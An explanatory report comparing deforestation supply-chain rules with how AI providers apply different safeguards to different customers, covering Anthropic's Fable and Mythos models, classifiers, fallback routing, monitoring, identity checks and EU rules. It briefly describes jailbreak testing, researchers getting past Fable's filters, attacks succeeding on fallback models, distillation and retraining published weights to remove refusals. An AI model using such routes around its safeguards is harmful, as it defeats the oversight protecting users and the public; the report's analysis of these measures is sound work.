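A company can meet a strict bank's conditions and still clear forest by choosing which projects the bank's loan funds. If it needs $60 million for old plantations and $40 million for a new one on forest land, it can borrow the $60 million from the strict bank and use its own cash to clear the forest. To prevent this, the bank has to apply its conditions to the whole corporate group, including joint ventures.

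The European due diligence directive largely exempts banks and insurers from checking the effects of their investments and financial services, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor argued that the directive should include finance, because European institutions play a disproportionate part in funding deforestation.

### The producers' objections

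Many producers object that foreign buyers demand changes without paying for them. "Europeans want everything but do not want to pay for anything," one Brazilian soy industry representative told Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor. Sotirov replies that compliance with the EUDR costs about 0.1 percent of a company's annual revenue and less than 2 percent of its net profit. Those figures cover tracing, training and reporting, but they don't seem to include the income that a landowner gives up by leaving forest standing where the law allows clearing. For many farmers in the Cerrado, that lost income is larger than the compliance costs, and a company-wide rule makes it harder for them to avoid the loss by selling to China.

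Some farmers therefore want Europe to pay for conservation directly. Payments would address the complaint about fairness, but buyers would also be paying landowners who never intended to clear anything.

Smallholders have a stronger case, because they can lose customers without having cleared any forest. The due diligence directive requires companies to give small suppliers proportionate support where necessary, such as training or, if compliance would threaten a supplier's survival, loans or guaranteed purchases. Companies must also pay for independent checks on these suppliers. Sotirov reports that producers in Indonesia have pushed the government to require that smallholders provide at least 10 to 20 percent of the supply for European markets. Cargill has begun buying certified fruit directly from smallholders in West Kalimantan, which gives the farmers a better price. A minimum share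 for smallholders may be necessary elsewhere if European buyers keep preferring plantation oil.

Producer governments also object that Europe is overriding their laws, and one Brazilian farmer told the EU to respect "the autonomy of countries and their national legislation". Sotirov answers that the EUDR treats European and foreign producers alike and is compatible with world trade rules. That is a reasonable defence of a rule about what Europeans buy, but it is less convincing for a company-wide duty, which can affect soy that a Brazilian farmer grows legally and sells to China. Supporters of such a duty have to argue that a company with a large European business is responsible for its conduct everywhere.

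National schemes largely avoid this objection because producer governments write the rules themselves, but those governments may want to protect less forest than European buyers do.

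## How an AI provider can give different customers different safeguards

A soy exporter needs two sets of silos to serve two markets, but an AI provider can use the same computers and apply different safeguards to each customer's requests. This is possible because most customers never receive the model itself. They send requests over the internet, and the provider runs the model and returns the answers.

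An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. A model-level safeguard is a safety property trained into the weights. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help build a bomb, every copy of the model keeps that behavior unless someone trains it away. Deployment-level safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and identity checks, are outside the model, so the provider can switch them on for one customer and off for another.

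### One model under two names

The clearest documented case is Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) and $40 per million output tokens.

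Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request sent to Fable. If they flag a request as risky, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A Mythos customer approved for that kind of work would get an answer from the stronger model.

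For most other work, Fable and Mythos are nearly the same product. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The gap was wider on a programming test, where Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026).

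Gangwar (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos lacks Fable's cyber and biology safeguards. Anthropic removes these safeguards to varying degrees. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
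| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Even the highest level prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Biologists apply through a separate programme. In June, Anthropic planned to give some of them Fable 5 with its biology safeguards removed and its cyber safeguards in place. A provider that can switch two filters on or off separately can offer four versions of a product from one set of weights, and with ten filters it could offer 1,024.

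Customers can also benefit from the less restricted model without using it directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. The product scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers see these suggestions but cannot ask Mythos for anything else.

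### Why this is not diversion

Diversion sends soy from newly cleared land to a Chinese crushing plant because the plant asks no questions about it. Fable and Mythos reverse this pattern. Customers who prove nothing about themselves get the strict version, and those who pass the most checks, such as a security firm seeking Mythos, get the fewest restrictions.

The harm also happens at a different time. A farmer clears forest before the buyer receives any soy, so even a trustworthy buyer can't make that soy harmless. Cyber safeguards are meant to prevent harm that the customer might do later with the model. A filter that stops a criminal from breaking into a hospital's network will also obstruct a security firm that the hospital has hired to test it. If the provider has vetted the firm properly, removing the filter for that firm could make the hospital safer.

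AI diversion, by contrast, would mean selling a less safe version to customers who don't demand safeguards. Suppose a hospital chain insists that a second model check every answer about drug doses, at a cost of 2 cents an answer. The provider agrees, but leaves the check out of the version it sells to a cheap dieting app because the app's owner never asked for it. The app's users would then get a less safe product. Anthropic's method of running one model with different protections would also make this kind of split easy.

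### Trained behaviour

Changing the weights is an expensive way to make a second version, because the developer has to train, test and maintain two models. But a developer that wanted to sell a less restricted model might already have one to start from. While training Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also had a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which it used in some of its tests.

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of custom models for US national security agencies, and said that they refused less often when working with classified information. Only people in classified environments could use these models, so ordinary customers could not compare them with the public ones.

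Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they share the behavior that training produced, including its flaws. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for deception and cooperation with misuse, and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because it was the same model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Fable 5.1 presumably has the same weakness on subjects that its extra filters don't cover.

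Customers can question a model that runs on the provider's servers, but they can't inspect its weights. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so they can see what the training changed. If someone stole the weights of an unrestricted version, they would have a model that answers dangerous requests, and the developer could not recall it.

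### Filters on requests and answers

A filter takes less work to build than a second model, but Fable's still took a lot. In the month before the June launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Most of that effort went into Fable, the restricted version. Mythos needed fewer filters, so it took less work to protect.

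Users bear much of the remaining burden, because Anthropic flags some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attempts to plan an attack. A filter that catches 99 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other requests will flag 99 attempts and 9,999 harmless requests. About 99 percent of the flagged requests are therefore harmless, and many probably come from security staff whose normal work looks like an attack.

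A provider therefore has good reason to exempt professionals it can vet. Biologists had the same difficulty with Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after Anthropic narrowed the filter, so Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Outsiders can test a filter by sending requests and reading the answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's original and revised safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that they were extremely strong. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

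Ordinary users can detect filters too. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, some users thought Anthropic had made the model worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm showed within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

A test result can go out of date quickly because a provider can change a filter without releasing a new model. According to the change log in Fable 5's system card, Anthropic revised its safeguard on requests about developing advanced language models so that these requests now go to an Opus model.

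If a filter fails, an unvetted customer gets an answer meant only for vetted users. Switching to a weaker fallback model doesn't remove the danger either. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The fallback limits what an attacker can gain, but it needs its own safeguards.

### Monitoring

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default, whether customers buy access directly or through a cloud company. Some businesses don't want anyone to store their data, and Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

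Customer demand can weaken a safeguard. Anthropic is building a system that would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any data retention. The classifiers can presumably still check each request as it arrives, but Anthropic can't look back through past requests for a pattern.

Security firms in the verification programme normally have to accept data retention. But a firm that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption when working on its own systems, so the provider may hold the fewest records on some of the customers it restricts least.

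Monitoring also affects where vetted customers can buy access. Those on Amazon's Bedrock platform must wait for the new monitoring system before joining the programme. Those on Google's Agent Platform can join now if they share their data with Anthropic.

Monitoring is much harder for outsiders to verify than a filter. A customer can read the retention policy but can't see whether anybody examines the data. A tester might have to imitate a long campaign of misuse to find out whether anyone notices. If monitoring fails, the provider may learn about the misuse only from a victim.

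### Identity checks and contract terms

A provider has to identify a customer before relaxing its filters for them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside verification firm, collects and holds the images.

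These checks take time and exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the longer reviews. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a client reference or a sample of recent work. A talented newcomer with no track record can apply only for the lowest level, much as a smallholder without land documents has trouble selling certified palm oil.

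A provider can learn little from an identity check about what a customer will do later, so the contract has to cover that. By default, approved organisations may use their access only for their own security. A firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the firm's own staff must run the model and review the results before clients see them. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients send requests to the less restricted model themselves.

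These terms work much like the chain of custody in palm oil, but they link each use of the model to a vetted customer. Software enforces some of them. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra users. Other conditions depend more on trust. For example, applicants for Red Team Access attest that they run background checks on staff.

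If a criminal takes over an approved account, the provider may mistake an attack for authorised work. This is presumably why Anthropic requires strong login protection, a requirement it will tighten for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Anthropic can also withdraw access at any time, but the criminal may already have caused harm by then.

### The order to exclude foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's systems couldn't separate customers that way. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

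The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only what weaker models could already do, and objected to the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

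The episode resembles the cases Bradford found of firms applying one rule everywhere because they couldn't divide their markets. Here, everyone lost the product. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Under the next order, a provider with such controls could exclude foreigners and keep serving Americans.

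### National versions and withdrawals

A company can withdraw its product from a country or offer a different version there, and OpenAI has done both in Italy. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access about four weeks later, with an age check for new Italian users and a form that people throughout the EU could use to object to the company training models on their data.

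The Chinese company DeepSeek agreed to make an Italian version of its chatbot. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that the chatbot's answers might be false. The authority closed the case in return for binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026). The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) describes the Italian version as the company's first for a specific country.

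The changes to DeepSeek's Italian version are modest. Italian Competition Authority (2026) describes a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before sign-up. Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* adds that DeepSeek promised another banner for legal, medical and financial questions, and an Italian translation of its terms.

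The authority also accepted commitments from the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of the chatbot Nova AI, and found no infringement in any of the three cases. The companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

Translated warnings cost little, and DeepSeek can easily limit them to Italy. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology that reduces false answers. If that work improves the model itself, the company has little reason to keep a less accurate one for other countries. Anyone in Italy can check for the warnings by opening the app, but judging the investment requires access to DeepSeek's accounts and research.

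Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more serious case. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok without their consent, the social network X announced two restrictions. The first applied to all users and was meant to stop Grok's account on X from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. The second blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in countries where this was illegal.

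A national block like this restricts the people who make the images, but their victims may live in another country. Suppose Norway bans such images and a neighbouring country doesn't. The block stops a user in Norway from making an image of anyone, but someone across the border can still make one of a Norwegian. Location checks are also sometimes wrong, so some users will get the wrong country's version.

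A company that already has computers in the right places can separate its service by region fairly cheaply. Anthropic charges 10 percent more to process Fable 5.2 requests only in the United States. That option doesn't change the safeguards against misuse, but its price is one of the few published for a regional version of an AI service.

In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features, Apple Intelligence, from the EU that year because of European rules requiring its products to work with competitors' products. It chose to wait rather than adapt the features, which reached European iPhones in spring 2025. The dispute was about competition law, so the delay is weak evidence about whether a company would withdraw a product to avoid a safety rule.

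### The chat product and the developer interface

Two customers can get different safeguards just by using the same model through different channels. Most people use a chat website or app. Software companies usually connect their own products to the model through a developer interface, which gives them more control but requires more setup.

A provider can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation on its chat service. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat website, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A developer who leaves out such instructions doesn't get that improvement. Fable's switch to a weaker model is automatic in most of Anthropic's own applications, but developers must set it up themselves.

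Safety test results from one channel may not hold for the other. A business that buys an AI product from another company often won't know how that company configured it. The buyer could ask for the settings, or test the finished product instead of relying on results for the provider's own chatbot.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's filters, monitoring and identity checks do not apply to copies that other people run. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model and train it further, which can remove its refusals. The developer pays nothing for the retrained version because someone else makes it.

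Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to examine, since researchers can test the actual file instead of a service that may change. But nobody can track every copy or confirm which safeguards each user has added. After the Amazon report, Anthropic could tighten Fable's filter for all its customers. A developer that finds a similar weakness in published weights can release a better version, but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

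A provider can use a licence to treat regions differently. In September 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.2, some versions of which could interpret images. The licence withheld rights to these versions from people living in the EU and companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them. Meta did not offer European developers a safer version instead. It had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision.

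Even if a company keeps its model's weights private, another developer can copy the model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for attempts to distill Fable, partly because a developer might release the copy without appropriate safeguards.

### Motives for splitting a product

The table sorts the cases by their most likely motive. It also shows whether customers got a second version or lost access.

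| Case | Main motive | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | Trusted access | Made a second version with fewer restrictions for vetted customers |
| Claude Gov, 2025 | Customer demand | Made a second version for national security agencies |
| Fable 5.2 without data retention, 2026 | Customer demand | Dropped one safeguard for eligible customers |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2026 | Legal duty | Made a second version with more warnings |
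| Grok's national image blocks, 2026 | Legal duty | Made a stricter version for some countries |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Legal duty | Withdrew both models everywhere |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Legal duty | Withdrew, then returned with changes |
| Apple Intelligence in the EU, 2024 | Avoiding compliance cost | Delayed the launch |
| Llama 3.2 licence, 2024 | Avoiding compliance cost | Withheld some models from EU developers |

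Companies often have overlapping motives, and they choose how to describe them. Anthropic also restricted Claude Gov to trusted users. Vetted security firms are paying customers, and serving them is also a way to improve defences. Apple and Meta may have wanted to pressure European lawmakers as well as avoid compliance costs.

The agencies wanted fewer refusals and the businesses wanted less data storage, whereas European food companies that wanted certified palm oil asked their suppliers to do more. A customer that wants stricter safeguards can often add its own filters, so it may never ask the provider for a separate version.

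Of these cases, Grok's national image blocks most resemble diversion. X applied the stricter rule where the law required it and left the function available elsewhere, much as a soy trader can keep one silo for Europe and sell the rest to China.

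## Whether demand from some AI customers would protect everyone else

If a second version of Grok had been expensive to maintain, X might have applied its national image blocks everywhere. The cost of maintaining separate versions largely determines whether strict customers and countries protect everyone else.

### Leave, comply everywhere or sell two versions

A company that faces a strict EU rule first decides whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it can sell the compliant version everywhere or keep a second version for other countries, which is called differentiation. Siegmann and Anderljung analysed this choice in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They adapted Bradford's conditions for a Brussels Effect, mainly by considering how much it costs a firm to divide a product instead of whether it can.

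In their account, the company sells one version everywhere if:

*R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D*

All these amounts are for business outside the EU. *R₁* is what the compliant version would earn there, and *V₁* is the compliance cost that grows with those sales. *R₂* and *V₂* are the corresponding amounts for a non-compliant version. *F* is the fixed cost of making that version meet other countries' rules, and *D* is the cost of developing and maintaining two versions. The cost of designing the compliant version appears on neither side because the company must pay it anyway to stay in Europe.

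*D* depends on how early the two versions diverge. A developer collects data, trains a model, adjusts it for particular uses and then builds the interface. If a rule requires different training data, the company may have to train a second model from scratch, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". A required on-screen notice can be added at the end and shown only to users with European internet addresses. Tesla also diverged late when driver-assistance rules changed in 2018, limiting Autopilot in Europe through a software update and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

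*V₁* can be large even after the design work is finished. Between 15,000 and 35,000 people moderated content for Facebook, according to one 2021 report, and a company needs more moderators as it gains users. *R₁* could be higher or lower than *R₂*, because some foreign customers would pay more for a product they trust, while others would resent a higher price or missing features.

### The duties they expected to spread

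Siegmann and Anderljung thought large companies would stay in Europe, which they estimated at no less than 15 percent of the world AI market, and expected parts of the act to spread. Alex Engler was more sceptical in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, which Brookings published two months earlier. Engler argued that software is much more flexible than a factory's conveyor belt, so a developer that builds separate hiring systems for separate countries might follow the EU's rules only in Europe. The table compares their forecasts.

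| What the draft act covered | Siegmann and Anderljung | Engler |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and similar products | Likely to spread | Likely to spread, but foreign companies and governments would help to shape the rules |
| Hiring and staff management | Plausible, especially on international platforms | Likely on international platforms such as LinkedIn, much less so elsewhere |
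| Government uses | Unlikely, because these markets are mostly national | Might inspire other countries, no more |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, depending on the final law and on early forking | No forecast |
| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot | A weak effect, unless customers see disclosure as a sign of quality | Likely on most websites, less likely in apps made for one country |
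| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Mostly limited to the EU |

They agreed that a company would extend documentation and record-keeping to customers outside Europe, because these cost little to reuse. Human oversight takes staff time for every system, so Engler expected many companies to drop it where no law required it.

### What has happened since

The final act covers general-purpose models, which the European Commission's first draft did not mention. Their providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Every provider must document its models and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

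Providers can show that they comply with their legal duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories and noted that the duties bind companies whether or not they sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

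A signature does not show what a company does outside Europe, and no survey seems to cover this. For general-purpose models, the duties favour Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast, because a developer that tests one set of weights for dangerous abilities has tested it for customers in every country, and guarding those weights against theft also protects people outside Europe.

But the EU may not deserve the credit. Anthropic and OpenAI both published company-wide policies on dangerous capabilities in 2023, well before the duties applied. The EU's rules made a difference only where they led companies to go beyond those policies or kept companies from abandoning them.

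Changes made late have been easier to confine to one country. xAI accepted the EU's safety chapter, which mostly concerns the model and the company, while Grok's image blocks varied by country. DeepSeek's warning for Italian users is evidence against Engler's forecast that simple notices would spread to other countries, though the Italian case arose under consumer law, not the AI Act.

Most of the other forecasts concerned "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and hiring software. Many of the act's duties for these systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Either way, companies have had little time to show what they will do abroad. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, also judged it too soon to test the act's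 worldwide effect empirically.

An older EU privacy law, a famous case of the Brussels Effect, suggests how partial that effect can be. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58 percent of popular websites gave Americans both the right to erase their data and the right to take it elsewhere, as the law requires for Europeans.

Few other governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that scholars' explanations include the law's complexity and its mix of product-safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Without similar laws elsewhere, protection outside Europe depends on what companies choose to do.

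### A safe model can be copied

The Dutch feed manufacturer in the soy example could only get more compliant soy if the Chinese plant got less. By contrast, if an AI provider trains a model to refuse requests for bomb designs and sells it to a bank, it can sell the same model to a bakery without taking anything from the bank.

Strict customers therefore don't normally make the product worse for others. The bakery might get a version without the safeguard, but it had none before the bank asked for one. This comparison with soy is an inference from how the two industries work, and neither Siegmann and Anderljung nor Engler makes it.

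Sorting is still possible with resources that a provider cannot copy. Suppose a provider employs 20 people to review suspicious activity for all its customers. A bank demands constant review, and the provider assigns eight of the 20 to the bank instead of hiring more. This makes the bank safer but leaves 12 reviewers for the other customers. The provider has given the strict customer a larger share of a fixed supply, as the soy exporter did. Scarce safety researchers could move between projects in the same way.

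### When 30 percent of customers ask for a safeguard

Copying a trained behaviour takes almost no extra resources, but filters and monitoring use computing power and staff time whenever customers use the model. An example with invented figures shows why this difference matters. A provider earns $1,000 million a year, and customers who bring in 30 percent of that ($300 million) will leave unless they get a certain safeguard. The other customers don't mind either way.

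The table shows the yearly cost of two possible safeguards. Training the model to behave differently costs $20 million and has no running cost. A filter with human monitoring costs $10 million to build, plus running costs of 4 percent of the revenue from the customers it covers.

| Illustrative yearly cost ($ million) | Trained behaviour | Filter with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the safeguard | 20 | 10 |
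| Running it for the demanding 30 percent | 0 | 12 |
| Running it for the other 70 percent | 0 | 28 |
| Maintaining a second version without it | 15 | 2 |
| **Total if everyone gets it** | **20** | **50** |
| **Total if only the demanding 30 percent get it** | **35** | **24** |

The provider gives the trained behaviour to everyone, because a second model would cost an extra $15 million. It gives the filter only to customers who ask for it, which saves $26 million. At these costs, it would extend the filter to everyone only if more than 95 percent of its revenue came from demanding customers, or if the running cost fell below about 0.3 percent of revenue.

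As in Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality, the development cost doesn't affect the decision to split, but it affects whether the provider builds the safeguard at all. Suppose half of the provider's revenue is profit before these costs. The demanding customers are worth $150 million a year, so the provider would pay $20 million to keep them. If they brought in only 3 percent of revenue, they would be worth $15 million, and the provider would give up their business. The other customers would then lose a protection that they would have received without asking.

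The calculation changes if the other customers dislike the safeguard. A model trained to be cautious may also refuse harmless requests. If these refusals reduce revenue from the other customers by 3 percent, the provider loses $10.5 million in profit, which is still less than the cost of a second model. If they reduce it by 5 percent, the provider loses $17.5 million, which is more than a second model would cost, so it will sell two versions.

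Real providers don't publish costs in this form, so outsiders can't tell which of their safeguards fall on which side. The second version may cost less than $15 million if the developer starts from a less restricted model it already has.

### A protected customer can still be harmed

Deforestation happens before a buyer receives the soy. An AI model can cause harm while the developer is training it, when staff use it inside the company, when a customer misuses it, or after somebody steals the weights. A safeguard on one customer's account affects few of these cases.

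Checking every answer about drug doses makes a wrong dose less likely at the hospital chain. But a criminal with an ordinary account at the same provider could use an unfiltered version of the model to break into the chain's network. A thief who copied the weights could do the same, and the stolen file would not include the chain's extra check.

This gives self-interested AI customers a reason to care about what the provider sells to others. The Dutch feed manufacturer has much less reason to care about soy sold to China. Clearing land in the Cerrado contributes to climate change, which affects the company too, but nobody can use the soy as a weapon against it.

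Even so, a customer acting alone would seldom pay to protect the rest. In the illustration, filtering everyone costs the provider $26 million a year more than filtering only the demanding customers. Suppose 300 demanding customers each lose $100,000 a year to attacks by criminals using the unfiltered version. If the filter would stop all these attacks, extending it to everyone would save the 300 customers $30 million a year in total, which is more than the extra cost. But each customer would save only $100,000, so each would rather let the others pay.

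Joint demands could solve this, much as the Amazon Soy Moratorium did for traders. Insurers, large industry associations and governments buying for many agencies could ask for a company-wide rule as a condition of any contract. The clause would have to cover all the provider's services, because one that requires a filter "on the service supplied" would let the provider sell unfiltered services to other customers.

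### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

Customers can also press a provider to relax its rules. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and gave its own officials up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

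A provider can vary a contract for one customer at almost no cost, so based on cost alone, Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality would predict a separate contract for the Pentagon. But Anthropic refused, objecting to the uses themselves. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports its arguments that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

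The Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved away from Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Military users now had versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for government. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The removal took about two months longer than planned because several systems had Claude built into them, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the BBC's coverage.

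Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the military contractor Palantir, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Much of this work runs on Palantir's platform, so Sankar had reason to play down any disruption. Still, the Pentagon found substitutes within months.

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the disputed uses, but may not have stopped the military from using other AI models for them. Similarly, a soy trader's refusal to buy soy from newly cleared land may have little effect if another trader will buy it. The comparison is uncertain because public reports do not establish whether rivals' models refuse some of the same requests.

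The dispute also shows why a customer might worry about safeguards trained into a model, which it can't negotiate away as it could a contract clause. The appeals court that upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one, thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

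### What it costs a provider to refuse

A provider that turns down one customer normally loses only that customer's business. The US government tried to make Anthropic lose much more. President Trump banned its products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic claims the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

Suppose a provider gets 2 percent of its revenue from a defence ministry and another 20 percent from firms that also work for the ministry. Refusing the ministry's terms puts 2 percent of revenue at risk if the ministry can only stop its own purchases, but 22 percent if it can also make its contractors leave. Few companies would keep a company-wide rule with 22 percent of their revenue at risk. Mato Grosso put similar pressure on soy traders when it withdrew tax breaks from those that rejected legal soy,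 and most of them left the moratorium.

American courts have so far limited the pressure but not ended it. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that a parallel designation under a different law was unlawful retaliation and struck it down, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

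The appeals court's later ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

### Rival providers and published weights

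Even a provider that protects every customer can't protect people from its competitors' models. In the illustration, 300 demanding customers would save $30 million a year if the provider filtered everyone. If half the attacks continue because criminals switch to a rival's unfiltered model, the customers would save only $15 million and would no longer want to pay $26 million for the filtering. Leakage, measured as it is for forests, would then be 50 percent.

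The rate of leakage depends on how good the substitute is. A criminal who switches to a much weaker model may fail at the attack, so a safeguard on the strongest models could do a lot of good even when weaker ones are freely available. This benefit shrinks as the weaker models catch up. It also varies by type of harm, because almost any model can write a fraudulent email but few can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software.

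Customers have less influence over models whose weights are published. A customer can threaten to stop paying a provider, but nobody pays for a copy of a model that is already on thousands of computers. Customers who persuade a developer to train a safer model could still protect people who later use its published weights, at least until somebody retrains the model.

Competition can also help, because if banks and hospitals reward one provider for a better safeguard, its rivals may copy the method to win those customers. In the illustration, a rival that could copy the trained behaviour for $5 million instead of $20 million would need far fewer demanding customers to justify the expense. A published safety technique can spread between firms more easily than a new farming practice, because it needs no suitable land.

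### What certification schemes can teach

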